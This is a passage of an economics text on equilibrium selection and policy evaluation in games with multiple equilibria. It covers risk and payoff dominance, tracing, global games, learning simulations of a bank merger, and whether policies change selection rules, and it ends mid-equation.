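John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 general theory of equilibrium selection ranks equilibria in two ways. One is payoff dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is better for everyone. Here that is investing, which gives each player a payoff of 4 instead of 3.

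Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer when the other player's choice is uncertain. With two players and two actions, it is the equilibrium with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by deviating alone. A player who deviates from "both invest" loses 4 − 3 = 1, and one who deviates from "both stay out" loses 3 − 0 = 3. The products are 1 and 9, so staying out is risk-dominant. A player should invest only if the other will invest with a probability of at least 0.75.

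If the government pays a subsidy b to anyone who invests, the losses become 1 + b and 3 − b, which are equal when b = 1. A larger subsidy makes investing risk-dominant, but both equilibria remain until the subsidy reaches 3. Above 3, investing pays more than staying out even for a player who invests alone.

| Subsidy | Probability of the other investing that makes investing worthwhile | Payoff dominance selects | Risk dominance selects | Players who keep to staying out while they can |
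|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | invest | stay out | stay out |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | invest | stay out | stay out |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | invest | invest | stay out |
| 3.5 | any | invest | invest | invest |

With a subsidy of 0.5, both theories predict that the policy will have no effect on investment. Under payoff dominance the players already invest, so the government spends 1.0 without changing their behavior, whereas under risk dominance nobody invests and nobody collects the subsidy. With a subsidy of 1.5, risk dominance predicts that both players will switch to investing, while payoff dominance again predicts no change.

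*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme 2002), a survey of solution concepts, gives four conditions that are enough to single out risk dominance in games like this one. Any two equilibria must be ranked or tied. If the game is symmetric and the players prefer opposite equilibria, the two must tie. Making an equilibrium more attractive to one player must never count against it. Finally, two games with the same best replies must have the same ranking.

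Payoff dominance violates the last condition. Suppose each player receives an extra 2 whenever the other stays out. Players can't affect their own bonus, so their best replies don't change, and a player still needs the other to invest with a probability of at least 0.75 before investing is worthwhile. But both staying out now pays 5, more than the 4 from both investing, so payoff dominance selects staying out instead. Whether this is a fault depends on whether people consider only what they can change or also which outcome is best for everyone.

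### The same criteria in the entry game

Payoff dominance cannot select between the two pure equilibria of the entry game, because each firm prefers to be the sole entrant. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium where the product of the firms' losses from deviating alone is larger. At "firm 1 alone", firm 1 would lose a₁ by staying out and firm 2 would lose d − a₂ by entering, so the product is a₁(d − a₂). At "firm 2 alone", it is a₂(d − a₁). The first product is larger exactly when a₁ is larger than a₂, so risk dominance provides a theoretical basis for the rule "the more profitable firm enters".

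Harsanyi and Selten also need a solution when the firms are identical, as at (0.4, 0.4). They require the solution to depend only on the mathematical structure of the game, which does not distinguish between the firms. Only the mixed equilibrium treats them alike, so the theory selects it in all such markets, even if firm 1 has been the only entrant for years. A subsidy of 0.01 to firm 1 should make it the sole entrant in all of them. Requiring the solution to depend only on the game's structure also rules out selection by custom, by labels such as "husband" and "wife", or by a sunspot, so it is a much stronger requirement than invariance.

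### Which criterion comes first

When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten give priority to payoff dominance, arguing that rational players can rely on each other to do what is best for them all. Robert Aumann questioned whether players could establish that trust even by talking. In a slightly changed version of the investment example, staying out pays 3.1 when the other player invests. Each player then wants the other to invest, whatever they intend to do themselves. A promise to invest conveys no information, because a player who planned to stay out would make the same promise. Harsanyi and Selten conceded that free communication might not help unless players already treat payoff dominance as part of being rational. Harsanyi later gave up the priority of payoff dominance and adopted risk dominance in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995).

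Payoff dominance has a further problem in games with more than two players, which van Damme illustrates with a three-player game. Player 3 can end the game, which pays everyone 1, or let players 1 and 2 choose between A and B. If both choose A, all three get 2. If both choose B, players 1 and 2 get 3 each and player 3 gets nothing. If they choose differently, everyone gets nothing. The equilibrium in which player 3 lets the others choose and they choose A is better for everyone than ending the game. But once player 3 has let them choose, players 1 and 2 would both gain by agreeing on B. If player 3 foresees this, the equilibrium that payoff dominance selects will not occur.

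### The tracing procedure

The product of losses defines risk dominance only in games with two players and two actions. For larger games Harsanyi and Selten use the tracing procedure, which Harsanyi proposed in 1975 as a model of how players move from uncertain guesses about each other to an equilibrium. In the investment example without a subsidy, it works as follows:

1. Each player assigns a probability z to the other's playing the "invest" equilibrium, and would invest if z were above 0.75.
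2. Nobody knows the other's z, so each player treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The initial guess is therefore that the other will invest with probability 0.25.
3. Each player chooses a best reply to a mixture of two things, with weight t on the other's current plan and weight 1 − t on the initial guess.
4. The weight t rises gradually from 0 to 1, and the players adjust their plans whenever a different action becomes better. At t = 1 they are playing the original game, and their plans form an equilibrium of it.

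Investing has an expected payoff of 4 × 0.25 = 1 under the initial guess, so both players plan to stay out. These plans are already consistent and never change. With a subsidy b, the initial guess becomes (1 + b)/4 and the probability required to make investing worthwhile becomes (3 − b)/4. The guess exceeds the required probability when b is above 1, the same turning point as before.

The adjustment matters when the initial plans conflict. Suppose the players initially guess that player 1 will invest with probability 0.5 and player 2 with probability 0.8. Player 1 expects 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 from investing and plans to invest, while player 2 expects 2 and plans to stay out. As t rises, player 1 gives more weight to player 2's actual plan and expects only 3.2 × (1 − t) from investing. This falls below 3 when t passes 0.0625, and player 1 switches to staying out. Player 2 would have switched to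 investing only at t = 0.5, so both end up staying out. If both initial guesses had been 0.8, both would have ended up investing. As Harsanyi noted, the result depends heavily on the initial guesses, so the procedure needs a separate theory of where those guesses come from.

This linear version sometimes gives no single answer. If the guesses are 2/3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, both players want to switch at t = 0.25, and paths lead from there to more than one equilibrium. A logarithmic version avoids the tie by adding a small penalty that grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. Every player then uses every action with some probability, which leaves only one path, and the researcher finds where it leads as the penalty shrinks. The two versions agree whenever the linear one gives a single answer.

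### Logarithmic tracing in 2026

*Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) studies a related procedure that needs no initial guesses about the equilibria. The procedure starts with players choosing every action with equal probability, then increases the weight on payoffs relative to a logarithmic penalty. The results cover games in which players earn something only if they all choose the same action, though they may earn different amounts.

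For each action j, let aᵢⱼ be player i's payoff when everyone chooses j, and consider the function

fⱼ(u) = u / [(1 + a₁ⱼu)(1 + a₂ⱼu)…], with one factor for each player.

This function rises to a single peak and then falls. Dong and Zhang prove that if one action has a lower peak than all the others, the procedure leads to that action. As the weight on payoffs increases, that action reaches its peak first, and play then concentrates on it. With two players, it is also the action with the largest sum of square roots of the payoffs.

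Suppose, for example, that two firms gain from adopting the same technical standard and earn nothing if they adopt different ones.

| Standard | Payoffs to firms 1 and 2 | Total payoff | Product of payoffs | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 1 | **19** | 18 | 5.24 |
| B | 12, 4 | 16 | 48 | **5.46** |
| C | 7, 7 | 14 | **49** | 5.29 |

A firm that deviates alone loses its whole payoff, so risk dominance favours the standard with the largest product of the two firms' payoffs, which is C. Maximising joint profit gives A, and the new procedure gives B. Payoff dominance doesn't choose between the standards, because none is best for both firms.

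The square-root rule does not extend to three players. Dong and Zhang give an example in which one action gives the players payoffs of 16, 1 and 1, and another gives each of them 4.41. The rule favours the second action, because its square roots sum to 6.3 and those of the first sum to 6. The procedure nevertheless selects the first, whose peak is slightly lower (0.03340 against 0.03359). A researcher using tracing to predict the effect of a policy would therefore have to justify the exact form of the procedure, including its starting point and penalty. The justification would have to come from firms' observed behaviour, because the mathematics works for many versions of the procedure.

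### Mistakes and the long run

Stochastic stability gives a different reason for selecting the risk-dominant equilibrium. It assumes that players follow a simple habit and occasionally make mistakes, so they need no theory of what rational opponents would do. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published a version of the idea in 1993, and Peyton Young separately published another the same year.

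Suppose six players repeatedly play the investment game, each against the other five. In every period, each player chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous period, but does the opposite with a small probability ε. Investing is the best reply if at least four of the other five invested.

If everyone invests, two simultaneous mistakes are enough to end investment. The four players who still invest see only three others investing, so they stay out next time, and soon everyone does. If everyone stays out, it takes five simultaneous mistakes to get everyone investing. When each player has a probability ε = 0.05 of making a mistake in a given period, two or more of the six do so about once in 30 periods, but five or more do so only about once in 550,000. The group therefore spends almost all its time staying out. As ε approaches zero, the share of time it spends there approaches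 one, and the theory selects that equilibrium.

With a subsidy of 1.5, investing is the best reply if at least two of the others invested. Two mistakes are then enough to start everyone investing and five are needed to stop it, the reverse of the numbers without the subsidy. The long-run prediction therefore changes from staying out to investing, as it does under risk dominance.

However, a policy evaluation usually covers only a few years, which may be too short for the theory's long-run prediction to apply. With 102 players and no subsidy, it takes 26 simultaneous mistakes to end universal investment. At ε = 0.05, this would happen about once in 200 billion periods. A large industry that began by investing would therefore keep investing, whatever the theory predicts in the limit.

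Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, raise the more basic objection that the prediction assumes mistakes are equally likely in every situation. If "mistakes" are experiments, players who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to make them. Suppose the probability of a mistake in the six-player game is ε³ when everyone invests but ε when everyone stays out. The two mistakes needed to leave the investing equilibrium then have a probability of order ε⁶, compared with ε⁵ for the five needed to leave the equilibrium where everyone stays out. The group is now less likely to leave the investing equilibrium than the other one, so the prediction reverses.

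Bergin and Lipman prove that this problem is general. Any long-run prediction of the process without mistakes is also approximately the prediction of a process with suitably chosen small mistake rates. Their result requires the rates to approach zero at different speeds, so making mistakes ten times rarer in one situation would not change the limit. The number of mistakes needed still matters, but a researcher must also know how often players make mistakes in each situation and whether the policy would change that.

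### A small doubt about payoffs

In a global game, players are slightly uncertain about the payoffs, and each has private information about them. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) shows that in games with two players and two actions, the players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium when this uncertainty is vanishingly small.

The standard example comes from their work, and *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains it step by step. Investing yields s if the other player invests and s − 1 if not, and staying out gives zero. If both players know s, investing is always best when s is above 1 and staying out is always best when s is below 0. Between 0 and 1 there are two pure equilibria.

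Now suppose neither player knows s. Each sees a private signal equal to s plus a small, normally distributed error with mean zero. Before seeing the signals, the players regard every value of s as equally likely. A player with signal x therefore expects s to be x and believes the other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below x.

Suppose both players invest only when their signal is above some switch point k. A player whose signal is exactly k expects the other to invest with probability 1/2. The expected payoff from investing is then

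½k + ½(k − 1) = k − ½.

A player at the switch point must be indifferent between investing and staying out, so this must equal zero, which gives k = ½.

This shows that ½ is the only possible common switch point, but not that players must use one. The rest of the argument rules out strategies that no sensible player would use. A player with a signal below 0 expects to lose by investing even if the other invests, and so stays out. If a player's signal is just above 0, the chance is almost one half that the other's signal is below 0 and the other stays out. Investing therefore has an expected payoff of at most about −½, so this player stays out too. Knowing this, a player with a slightly higher signal also stays out, and so on.

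If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, successive rounds of this reasoning eliminate investing for signals below 0, 0.15, 0.25, 0.31 and 0.36, and the cutoff converges to 0.5. The same argument from the other end eliminates staying out for signals above 1, 0.85, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64, and this cutoff also converges to 0.5, so 0.5 is the only switch point that remains.

Smaller errors don't change this answer, but removing them brings back both equilibria. The reasoning also starts from values of s below 0 or above 1, so players must consider such values possible, even if s almost certainly lies between 0 and 1.

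The subsidy example is the same game in different units. Subtracting 3 from all its payoffs and dividing by 4 gives s = (1 + b)/4. Both equilibria exist until b = 3, where s = 1, and the switch point s = ½ corresponds to a subsidy of 1. With errors of 0.1 on the rescaled payoffs, each player's probability of investing is less than 1% without a subsidy and about 89% with a subsidy of 1.5. This calculation assumes that players learn nothing about the other payoffs from the subsidy, which may not be true of a real policy.

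Morris and Shin show that the switch point stays at ½ with very many players, if investing pays s − 1 plus the proportion of others who invest. Each player acts as if every proportion from 0 to 1 were equally likely. An economist can use this shortcut to find the equilibrium without assuming that real investors carry out all the rounds of reasoning.

With three or more players, global games and risk dominance can disagree. Suppose each of three players chooses between investing, which earns 1 if all three invest and 0 otherwise, and staying out, which earns 0.35. In the tracing procedure used to determine risk dominance, each player initially believes that each of the others will invest with probability 0.65. The chance that both invest is 0.65² = 0.42, which exceeds 0.35, so risk dominance selects investing. In the global game, a player treats zero, one and two other investors as equally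 likely. The chance that both others invest is then 0.33, which is below 0.35, so the player stays out.

### How easily players can tell states apart

These results assume that players receive their noisy signals without choosing them. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* (Morris and Yang, 2021) lets players choose what to learn about s at a small cost. Whether the equilibrium is still unique then depends on how hard it is to distinguish values of s that are very close.

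If players cannot perfectly distinguish nearby values of s, however much they spend on information, their probability of investing must rise continuously with s. As the cost of information approaches zero, only one equilibrium remains, and in it players switch to investing at the same value of s as in the global game. Signals equal to s plus a random error are one example of such imperfect information, but the result does not depend on that form.

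If players can easily tell any two values of s apart, however close, many equilibria return. Suppose everyone invests when s is above 0.3 and stays out when it is below. A player who knows that s is 0.301 expects everyone else to invest and earns 0.301 by joining them. At 0.299, nobody else invests, so a player who invested would lose 0.701. Everyone therefore wants to switch at exactly 0.3. The same argument works for any other switch point between 0 and 1.

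Economists often measure the cost of information by how much it reduces entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. This measure ignores the distance between states, so distinguishing 0.299 from 0.301 is no harder than distinguishing 0.1 from 0.9. Morris and Yang show that the multiple equilibria remain with this cost. They argue that nearby states are usually harder to distinguish than distant ones. This seems right for something like future demand, but less so for a published interest rate or tax rate, which firms can read exactly.

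Other small departures from common knowledge can select other equilibria. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2007 that a suitable departure can select any action that survives the repeated removal of unreasonable strategies in the original game. When s is between 0 and 1, both investing and staying out survive. David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner extended the global-game result to any number of players and actions, for games in which one player's higher action encourages others to choose higher actions. A single outcome still survives as the noise vanishes, but it can depend on fine details of the noise, and researchers almost never have data on those.

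### Learning after a bank merger

A researcher can simulate how players would learn to reach an equilibrium, instead of assuming that they reason their way to one. Lee and Pakes did this for a hypothetical merger of two banks in Pittsfield, Massachusetts. They took estimates of each bank's profits from a study by Joy Ishii, in which banks compete for customers by installing cash machines. The merger comes with an unexpected change in the cost of running a machine, and the banks then adjust their networks.

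Eight banks become seven, and the merged bank starts with nine machines, the combined number of the two old ones. The seven banks begin with (9, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 1) machines, which is not an equilibrium at any of the costs considered. There are 170,544 ways to divide up to 15 machines among seven banks. Lee and Pakes checked these allocations at four levels of the average cost shock per machine:

| Average cost shock | Number of equilibria | Total machines in each equilibrium |
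|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 3 | 10, 10, 12 |
| $15,000 | 3 | 11, 11, 12 |
| $10,000 | 2 | 11, 12 |
| $0 | 1 | 12 |

The equilibria at each cost were also very similar, with each bank's number of machines differing by at most one. The merged bank always had four or five machines, and two of the other banks never had any. A researcher could therefore predict without any theory of selection that the merged bank would close four or five of its nine machines.

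The small number of equilibria depends on the banks having branches in different places and offering different services. If the banks were identical, swapping their positions in an equilibrium would produce another equilibrium. The allocation (4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 1) alone would then give 210 equilibria. The result is encouraging for studies of established firms with fixed differences, but less so for new industries where similar firms have not yet chosen their positions.

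Lee and Pakes then simulated two kinds of learning. Under best-reply learning, each bank expects its rivals to do what they did in the last period. Under fictitious play, it expects them to repeat a combination of choices drawn at random from those they have made since the merger. In both cases, each bank estimates its future costs from the average of the cost shocks it has received so far. For each set of costs, Lee and Pakes ran 1,000 simulations of best-reply learning and 100 of fictitious play. Each simulation ended when the allocation had stayed the same for 50 periods.

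The two kinds of learning often led to different equilibria. These are two cases in which the standard deviation of the cost shocks equals their average:

| Average cost shock | Equilibrium | Selected under best-reply learning | Selected under fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | (5, 0, 3, 0, 1, 1, 2) | 33% | 90% |
| $20,000 | (4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 89% | 47% |

When costs varied less, the two learning rules nearly agreed in the first row but not in the second. With a standard deviation of a quarter of the average cost, the equilibrium in the first row occurred in 97% of simulations under best-reply learning and in all of them under fictitious play. For the second row, the figures were 82% and 41%.

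Even a large difference in selection has little effect for some purposes. In the first case, the average total number of machines is 11.3 under best-reply learning and 11.9 under fictitious play. A regulator interested in the total could ignore this difference, but it matters to the seventh bank, which has either one machine or two.

### Conflicting theories and testable predictions

The disagreements are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to replace data with theory. Payoff dominance and risk dominance give opposite answers in the simplest example above. Risk dominance, global games and logarithmic tracing can also differ in games that are only slightly more complicated. Lee and Pakes call the dependence on the learning process "disconcerting", because there was little empirical evidence on which process firms follow. A researcher who chooses a theory without such evidence is making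 an assumption about selection, just like one who assumes that a coin toss selects the equilibrium.

Defenders can reply that these assumptions are testable. Suppose many pairs of players face the investment game with subsidies between 0 and 3. Under payoff dominance, they all invest at every subsidy. Under risk dominance, they invest only when the subsidy exceeds 1. If pairs keep to an old equilibrium, those with the same subsidy behave differently depending on their history. Data from before a policy could therefore rule out some theories, such as payoff dominance if nobody invests without a subsidy.

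Researchers can also test different learning processes against each other. After a real merger, a bank that uses best-reply learning should respond fully to a rival's latest change, whereas one that uses fictitious play should respond gradually as the change makes up more of the rival's past behavior. Both processes might lead to the same final allocation, so researchers would need to observe the adjustment as well as the outcome.

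The evidence does not clearly favour one theory. In the highway contracts that Bajari and colleagues studied, both joint profit and the Nash product, which is related to risk dominance, made an equilibrium more likely to be selected. Even when the two criteria agree, players may not follow them. In the laboratory game of *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?*, only half the subjects chose the action that both criteria favoured.

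A researcher who uses a theory of learning must also know where the players start. Lee and Pakes could start their simulations from the banks' existing networks, but they warn that selection probably depends on historical events that researchers cannot observe. If two towns have the same payoffs after a merger but had different networks before it, the same learning process can lead them to different equilibria. The selection rule then depends on history as well as current payoffs, so a researcher who recomputes it for a new policy still needs data from before the change.

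## The case that a policy can change the selection rule

If history helps determine which equilibrium players choose, a policy that disturbs history may change which one they choose without changing their payoffs. Let e₀(g | w) be the probability of equilibrium g at payoff state w before a policy, and e₁(g | w) its probability afterwards. Critics of the invariance condition argue that these probabilities can differ even when the policy leaves the equilibrium actions at w unchanged.

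Lee and Pakes warn that selection may change with payoffs, which can happen under a fixed rule such as "the more profitable firm enters". The claim here is stronger, because it says the rule itself can change. For example, firm 1 might win half of the markets at (0.6, 0.5) before a policy and 80% of the markets at (0.6, 0.5) after it.

### The comparison with Lucas

Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) made a similar argument about the large statistical models that governments used for economic forecasts. The models' equations describe how people respond to their circumstances. People's best responses depend on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they should expect, so equations fitted to past behaviour fail under the new policy.

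One example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Researchers had estimated its effect by treating every tax change as permanent. But firms hurry to invest when they expect a credit to end soon. Lucas calculated that a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one would raise firms' desired capital by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied.

Like those equations, a selection rule summarises past behaviour that depended on expectations. If firm 2 stays out of a market only because it expects firm 1 to enter, a policy that changes this expectation changes the outcome.

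However, the reason for the change is different. In the tax example, a firm that kept its old investment plan would lose money, so theory predicts that it will change its plan and in which direction. In a contested market, a firm loses money if it abandons the old equilibrium alone, so each firm has a reason to keep to it as long as it expects its rival to. Farmer (2014), in *Rational Expectations and Animal Spirits*, draws a related contrast. If a model has a unique equilibrium, people's forecasting rule has to change when the economy's fundamentals do, because their forecasts must be right on average, whereas several forecasting rules can meet that requirement if there are many equilibria.

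The remedy is also less effective in games. Lucas thought economists could predict responses to a policy if the government announced it as a clear rule that everyone understood. But two firms can understand a subsidy perfectly and still have two equilibria to choose from. The comparison with the tax credit therefore shows that selection might change, but gives no general reason to expect it will. Whether it does depends on how the policy affects the players' expectations of each other.

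### New equilibria and broken precedents

The simplest case is a policy that creates a new equilibrium. Suppose two firms at (0.4, 0.4) toss a coin to decide which enters, and a new law lets them apply to open a shared shop. If both apply, each earns 0.5. A firm that applies alone earns nothing. "Firm 1 alone" and "firm 2 alone" are still equilibria, but "both apply" is now a third. The old rule gives no probability for it. Defenders of invariance can accept this, because Canen and Song's theorem does not generally apply to policies that change the available actions.

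A policy can also break a precedent. Suppose firm 1 has always run the only stall in a town square, and both firms expect last year's trader to return. The council then closes the square for a year of repairs. When the square reopens, payoffs are (0.4, 0.4) as before, but no one traded there the year before. If the firms now toss a coin, firm 1's probability of entry falls from 1 to 0.5.

The rule has changed if the researcher writes it as a function of payoffs alone, but a rule that also depends on last year's trader may hold both before and after the repairs. The researcher then needs data on squares with no recent trader. If no such squares existed before the repairs, past data contain no evidence about what the firms will do.

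The problem is harder if the researcher cannot see the relevant history. Suppose there are 100 old towns at (0.4, 0.4), and firm 1 trades in 80 of them because it arrived first. A subsidy of 0.5 to each firm then moves another 100 towns from (−0.1, −0.1) to (0.4, 0.4). Neither firm has traded in these new towns, and the firms split them evenly. Firm 1's share of all towns at (0.4, 0.4) falls from 80% to 65%, although nothing has changed in the old towns. A researcher who applied the old rule to the new towns would predict that firm 1 trades in 80% of them, when it actually trades in 50%.

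Chemla and Hennessy (2019), in *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, quote Leonid Hurwicz's 1962 remark that the concept of structure "is relative to the domain of modifications anticipated". For example, a selection rule based on precedent may survive changes in the tax rate but not a year of repairs.

### Announcements and anticipation

A policy announcement can help players coordinate even if the policy itself barely affects payoffs. In the investment game, a player is willing to invest only if the other will invest with a probability of at least 0.75, and a subsidy of 0.05 reduces this only to 0.7375. But if both players watch a minister announce the subsidy on television, and each expects the other to start investing as a result, the announcement acts as a sunspot. Both then invest, and neither regrets it.

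Ennis and Keister (2001), in *Optimal Policy with Probabilistic Equilibrium Selection*, give a similar example about online shopping, which becomes more useful as more people do it. People might expect it to become popular if and only if it is free of sales tax. That expectation would then be correct, and the difference between no tax and a very small tax could decide the future of the market. They add that such expectations are extremely difficult to model formally.

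Players may also respond to a policy before it begins. Suppose two firms have always split contested markets evenly. The government then publishes a plan to subsidize firm 2 starting in a year, and firm 2 begins to win 80% of the contested markets. It still wins 80% once the subsidy starts. A researcher who compares the last year before the subsidy with its first year would find no change in selection, even though the policy caused a large one.

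Chemla and Hennessy study this kind of error in estimates of firms' costs, not in selection. Their example uses the American corporate tax cut of 2017. Firms that expect a tax cut borrow less, because the tax deduction for interest will soon be worth less. A researcher who assumes that firms did not foresee the cut will attribute their low borrowing to high bankruptcy costs. In the calibrated example, the researcher overstates these costs eightfold.

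They propose a correction for cases in which the government acts on the researcher's advice. The researcher assumes that firms expect a particular policy, estimates the costs on that basis, and works out the best policy given those costs. If that policy differs from the assumed one, the researcher assumes the new policy and repeats the calculation until the two match. In a game with several equilibria, the researcher would also have to specify how expecting the policy affects selection.

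### What a policy reveals

A government often knows things that players do not, and players can learn from what it does. Suppose that staying out pays 3, while investing together pays 4 in good times and 2.4 in bad times, and only the government knows whether times are good or bad. If it offers a subsidy of 0.5 only in bad times, players who see the subsidy infer that investing together will pay 2.9. They stop investing because staying out pays more, even though the subsidy was meant to encourage investment.

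In that example the players' inference removes an equilibrium, but *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) shows that such inferences can also create equilibria. In its model, a central bank has promised to keep its currency at a fixed exchange rate, or peg, and many speculators each decide whether to attack the currency. An attacker gains 1 − r if the peg falls and loses r if it survives, where r rises with the interest rate. The bank gives up the peg if the share of speculators who attack is at least as large as the bank's strength. The bank knows its strength, while each speculator has only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of it.

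If the law fixes r, this is a basic global game with a unique equilibrium, in which the peg falls when the bank's strength is below 1 − r. At r = 0.2, banks weaker than 0.8 lose the peg. A researcher might conclude that raising r to 0.5 would let all banks stronger than 0.5 keep the peg.

That conclusion can fail if the bank itself chooses r. A very weak bank will not raise the rate to defend a peg that is worth little to it, and a very strong bank doesn't need to. Speculators who see a higher rate can therefore infer that the bank is somewhere in between. They can coordinate on different reactions to this news, and each reaction makes a different policy best for the bank.

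Suppose that r starts at 0.2, that each increase of 0.1 lowers the bank's payoff by 0.2, measured in the same units as its strength, and that the speculators' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Here are three of the many equilibria.

| Speculators' reaction to the rate | Banks that lose the peg | What a bank with strength 0.5 does |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | Those below 0.8 | Leaves r at 0.2 and loses the peg |
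| They stop attacking if r reaches 0.4 | Those below 0.4 | Raises r to 0.4 and keeps the peg |
| They stop attacking if r reaches 0.5 | Those below 0.6 | Leaves r at 0.2 and loses the peg |

In the second equilibrium, raising r to 0.4 costs 0.4, so banks with a strength below 0.4 leave r alone. Banks with a strength above about 0.55 also leave it alone, because so few speculators attack them that raising r would cost more than the attack.

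Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because the bank's best policy depends on expectations it does not control. They raise the same concern about emergency loans from the International Monetary Fund, which might calm a country's creditors or convince them that its finances are weak. Multiple equilibria remain even if each speculator sees the policy with some error.

This is consistent with the invariance condition, but it limits where Canen and Song's theorem applies. The theorem requires that players learn nothing from the policy about each other's private information, and here speculators learn about the bank. Data from a period when the law fixed r therefore cannot show what will happen when the bank can choose it.

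### Predictions that hold under every selection rule

Even in this model, some predictions do not depend on the selection rule. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, identify these predictions by repeatedly ruling out strategies that cannot be part of any equilibrium. They then let an arbitrary sunspot determine which equilibrium is played and ask what an outside observer who cannot see the sunspot could still predict.

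One prediction is that a weaker bank is at least as likely to lose the peg as a stronger one. In the example above, a bank with strength 0.3 loses it in all three equilibria, a bank with 0.5 in two, a bank with 0.7 in one, and a bank with 0.9 in none. If the three equilibria are equally likely, the probabilities of losing the peg are 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. Changing the selection rule changes the middle two figures, but it can't make the probability rise with strength.

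A second is that only banks of intermediate strength intervene. A third is that intervention becomes rare as speculators' information improves. In the table's second equilibrium, banks with strength between 0.40 and 0.55 raise the rate when the standard deviation of speculators' errors is 0.1. When it is 0.01, only banks between 0.40 and about 0.42 do.

The fourth concerns a bank that could commit to a rate before learning its own strength. Committing would guarantee a unique equilibrium, but the bank would prefer to do so only if it expected to be strong. Weak banks are always better off with the option to intervene, even though that option creates multiple equilibria.

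None of these predictions would hold if everyone knew the bank's strength exactly. Angeletos and Pavan note that in that version "almost anything goes". For example, the peg could fall at a strength of 0.7 because everyone attacks, yet survive at a strength of 0.3 because nobody does. Leaving the selection rule unrestricted therefore weakens a model's predictions much less when information is slightly imperfect, provided that the researcher can defend the assumptions about what each player knows.

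### Can a theory explain changes in beliefs?

In *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (2001), Morris and Shin object to explanations that rely on sunspots. If a bank run happens because depositors suddenly expect one, the model does not explain why their beliefs changed. It also gives no reason for runs to be more common at weak banks, although most people would expect them to be. Any prediction about a policy also depends on which equilibrium the economist has picked.

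They illustrate this with a simple bank. A patient depositor, meaning one who does not need the money early, gets a payoff of 0 from withdrawing early and r − s from waiting, where r is the logarithm of the bank's return on its investments and s is the share of the other patient depositors who withdraw early. If everyone knows r and it lies between 0 and 1, a run and no run are both equilibria. A 10% penalty on early withdrawals only shifts this range to between −0.11 and 0.89. If r is 0.45, both outcomes are possible with or without the penalty.

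If each depositor instead has a very accurate but imperfect private estimate of r, this becomes a global game with a single equilibrium. Depositors still run because they expect others to run, but r now determines those expectations, and they run when r is below 0.5. The penalty lowers this cut-off to 0.39, so it prevents a run at r = 0.45.

This is a good argument against treating every policy as a possible sunspot, but it requires private information to be precise enough compared with public information. Suppose the public forecast of r is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors in private estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02, there is one equilibrium. If that standard deviation is also 0.1, there are three, and depositors run when they expect r to be below about 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the equilibrium. A government that publishes precise forecasts could therefore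 bring back multiple equilibria.

Farmer does the opposite, making how people form beliefs a basic part of the model, alongside their preferences and the available technology. A "belief function" specifies how people use what they have observed to form expectations, and these expectations select the equilibrium. *Animal Spirits, Persistent Unemployment and the Belief Function* (Farmer 2010) uses this idea in a model of monetary policy with many possible unemployment rates. *The Importance of Beliefs in Shaping Macroeconomic Outcomes* (Farmer 2019) treats beliefs as an independent variable that selects the long-run equilibrium. Mason suggests in *Only Ever Equilibrium?* simply calling the belief function a convention.

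In the investment game, players with one belief function expect the others to do what they did last year. If nobody invested last year, nobody invests this year, even with a subsidy of 1.5. Under another belief function, players put a weight of 0.6 on last year's investment rate and 0.4 on whether the government has announced a programme. With the same history, an announcement leads them to expect a rate of 0.4, which is above the 0.375 needed with that subsidy, so they all invest.

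In both cases the belief function is the same before and after the policy, so Farmer's proposal is closer to invariance than it first appears. A policy can change selection, but only by changing the information that enters the function. This makes the proposal testable, though a researcher still has to estimate the function and show that the policy does not change it.

The second belief function is also flawed, because players expect an investment rate of 0.4 in the first year and the actual rate is 1. In a comment on the proposal, Farmer (2014) asked only that beliefs match rational expectations when the environment is stable. A blogger replying in *roger and me* (2015) wondered how the belief function would lead the economy to a new equilibrium after a change.

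### Selection through learning

Ennis and Keister take an intermediate view, in which chance helps select the equilibrium but payoffs determine the odds. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two technologies without knowing how costly the better one is or whether others will adopt it. They learn about both at the same time, and early luck can decide which equilibrium they reach.

Suppose a large group of people play a version of the investment game in which investing also brings a random gain or loss of 4.5. Gains and losses are equally likely, but nobody knows this. People begin by treating every possible probability of a gain as equally likely, and do the same for the probability that the others invest. After n observations, k of them favourable, their estimate of each probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

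Both estimates start at 1/2, so investing has an expected payoff of 4 × 0.5 = 2, and everyone stays out. Suppose the first random draw is a gain, which people can see even if they did not invest. They now estimate the probability of a gain at 2/3 and the probability that others invest at 1/3. Investing has an expected payoff of 4/3 + 4.5 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 2.83, which is still below 3. A second gain raises the expected payoff to 3.25, and people start investing. With a subsidy of 0.5, they start after the first gain. Once people invest, they also become more confident that others will do so.

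Ennis and Keister prove that making an action less risky in this sense strictly increases the probability that learning leads to its equilibrium. This affects the choice of policy. Let π be the probability of the good equilibrium, and let G and B be the values of the good and bad ones, all of which depend on the size of the subsidy. The government wants to maximise πG + (1 − π)B. At the best subsidy,

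π·G′ + (1 − π)·B′ + π′·(G − B) = 0,

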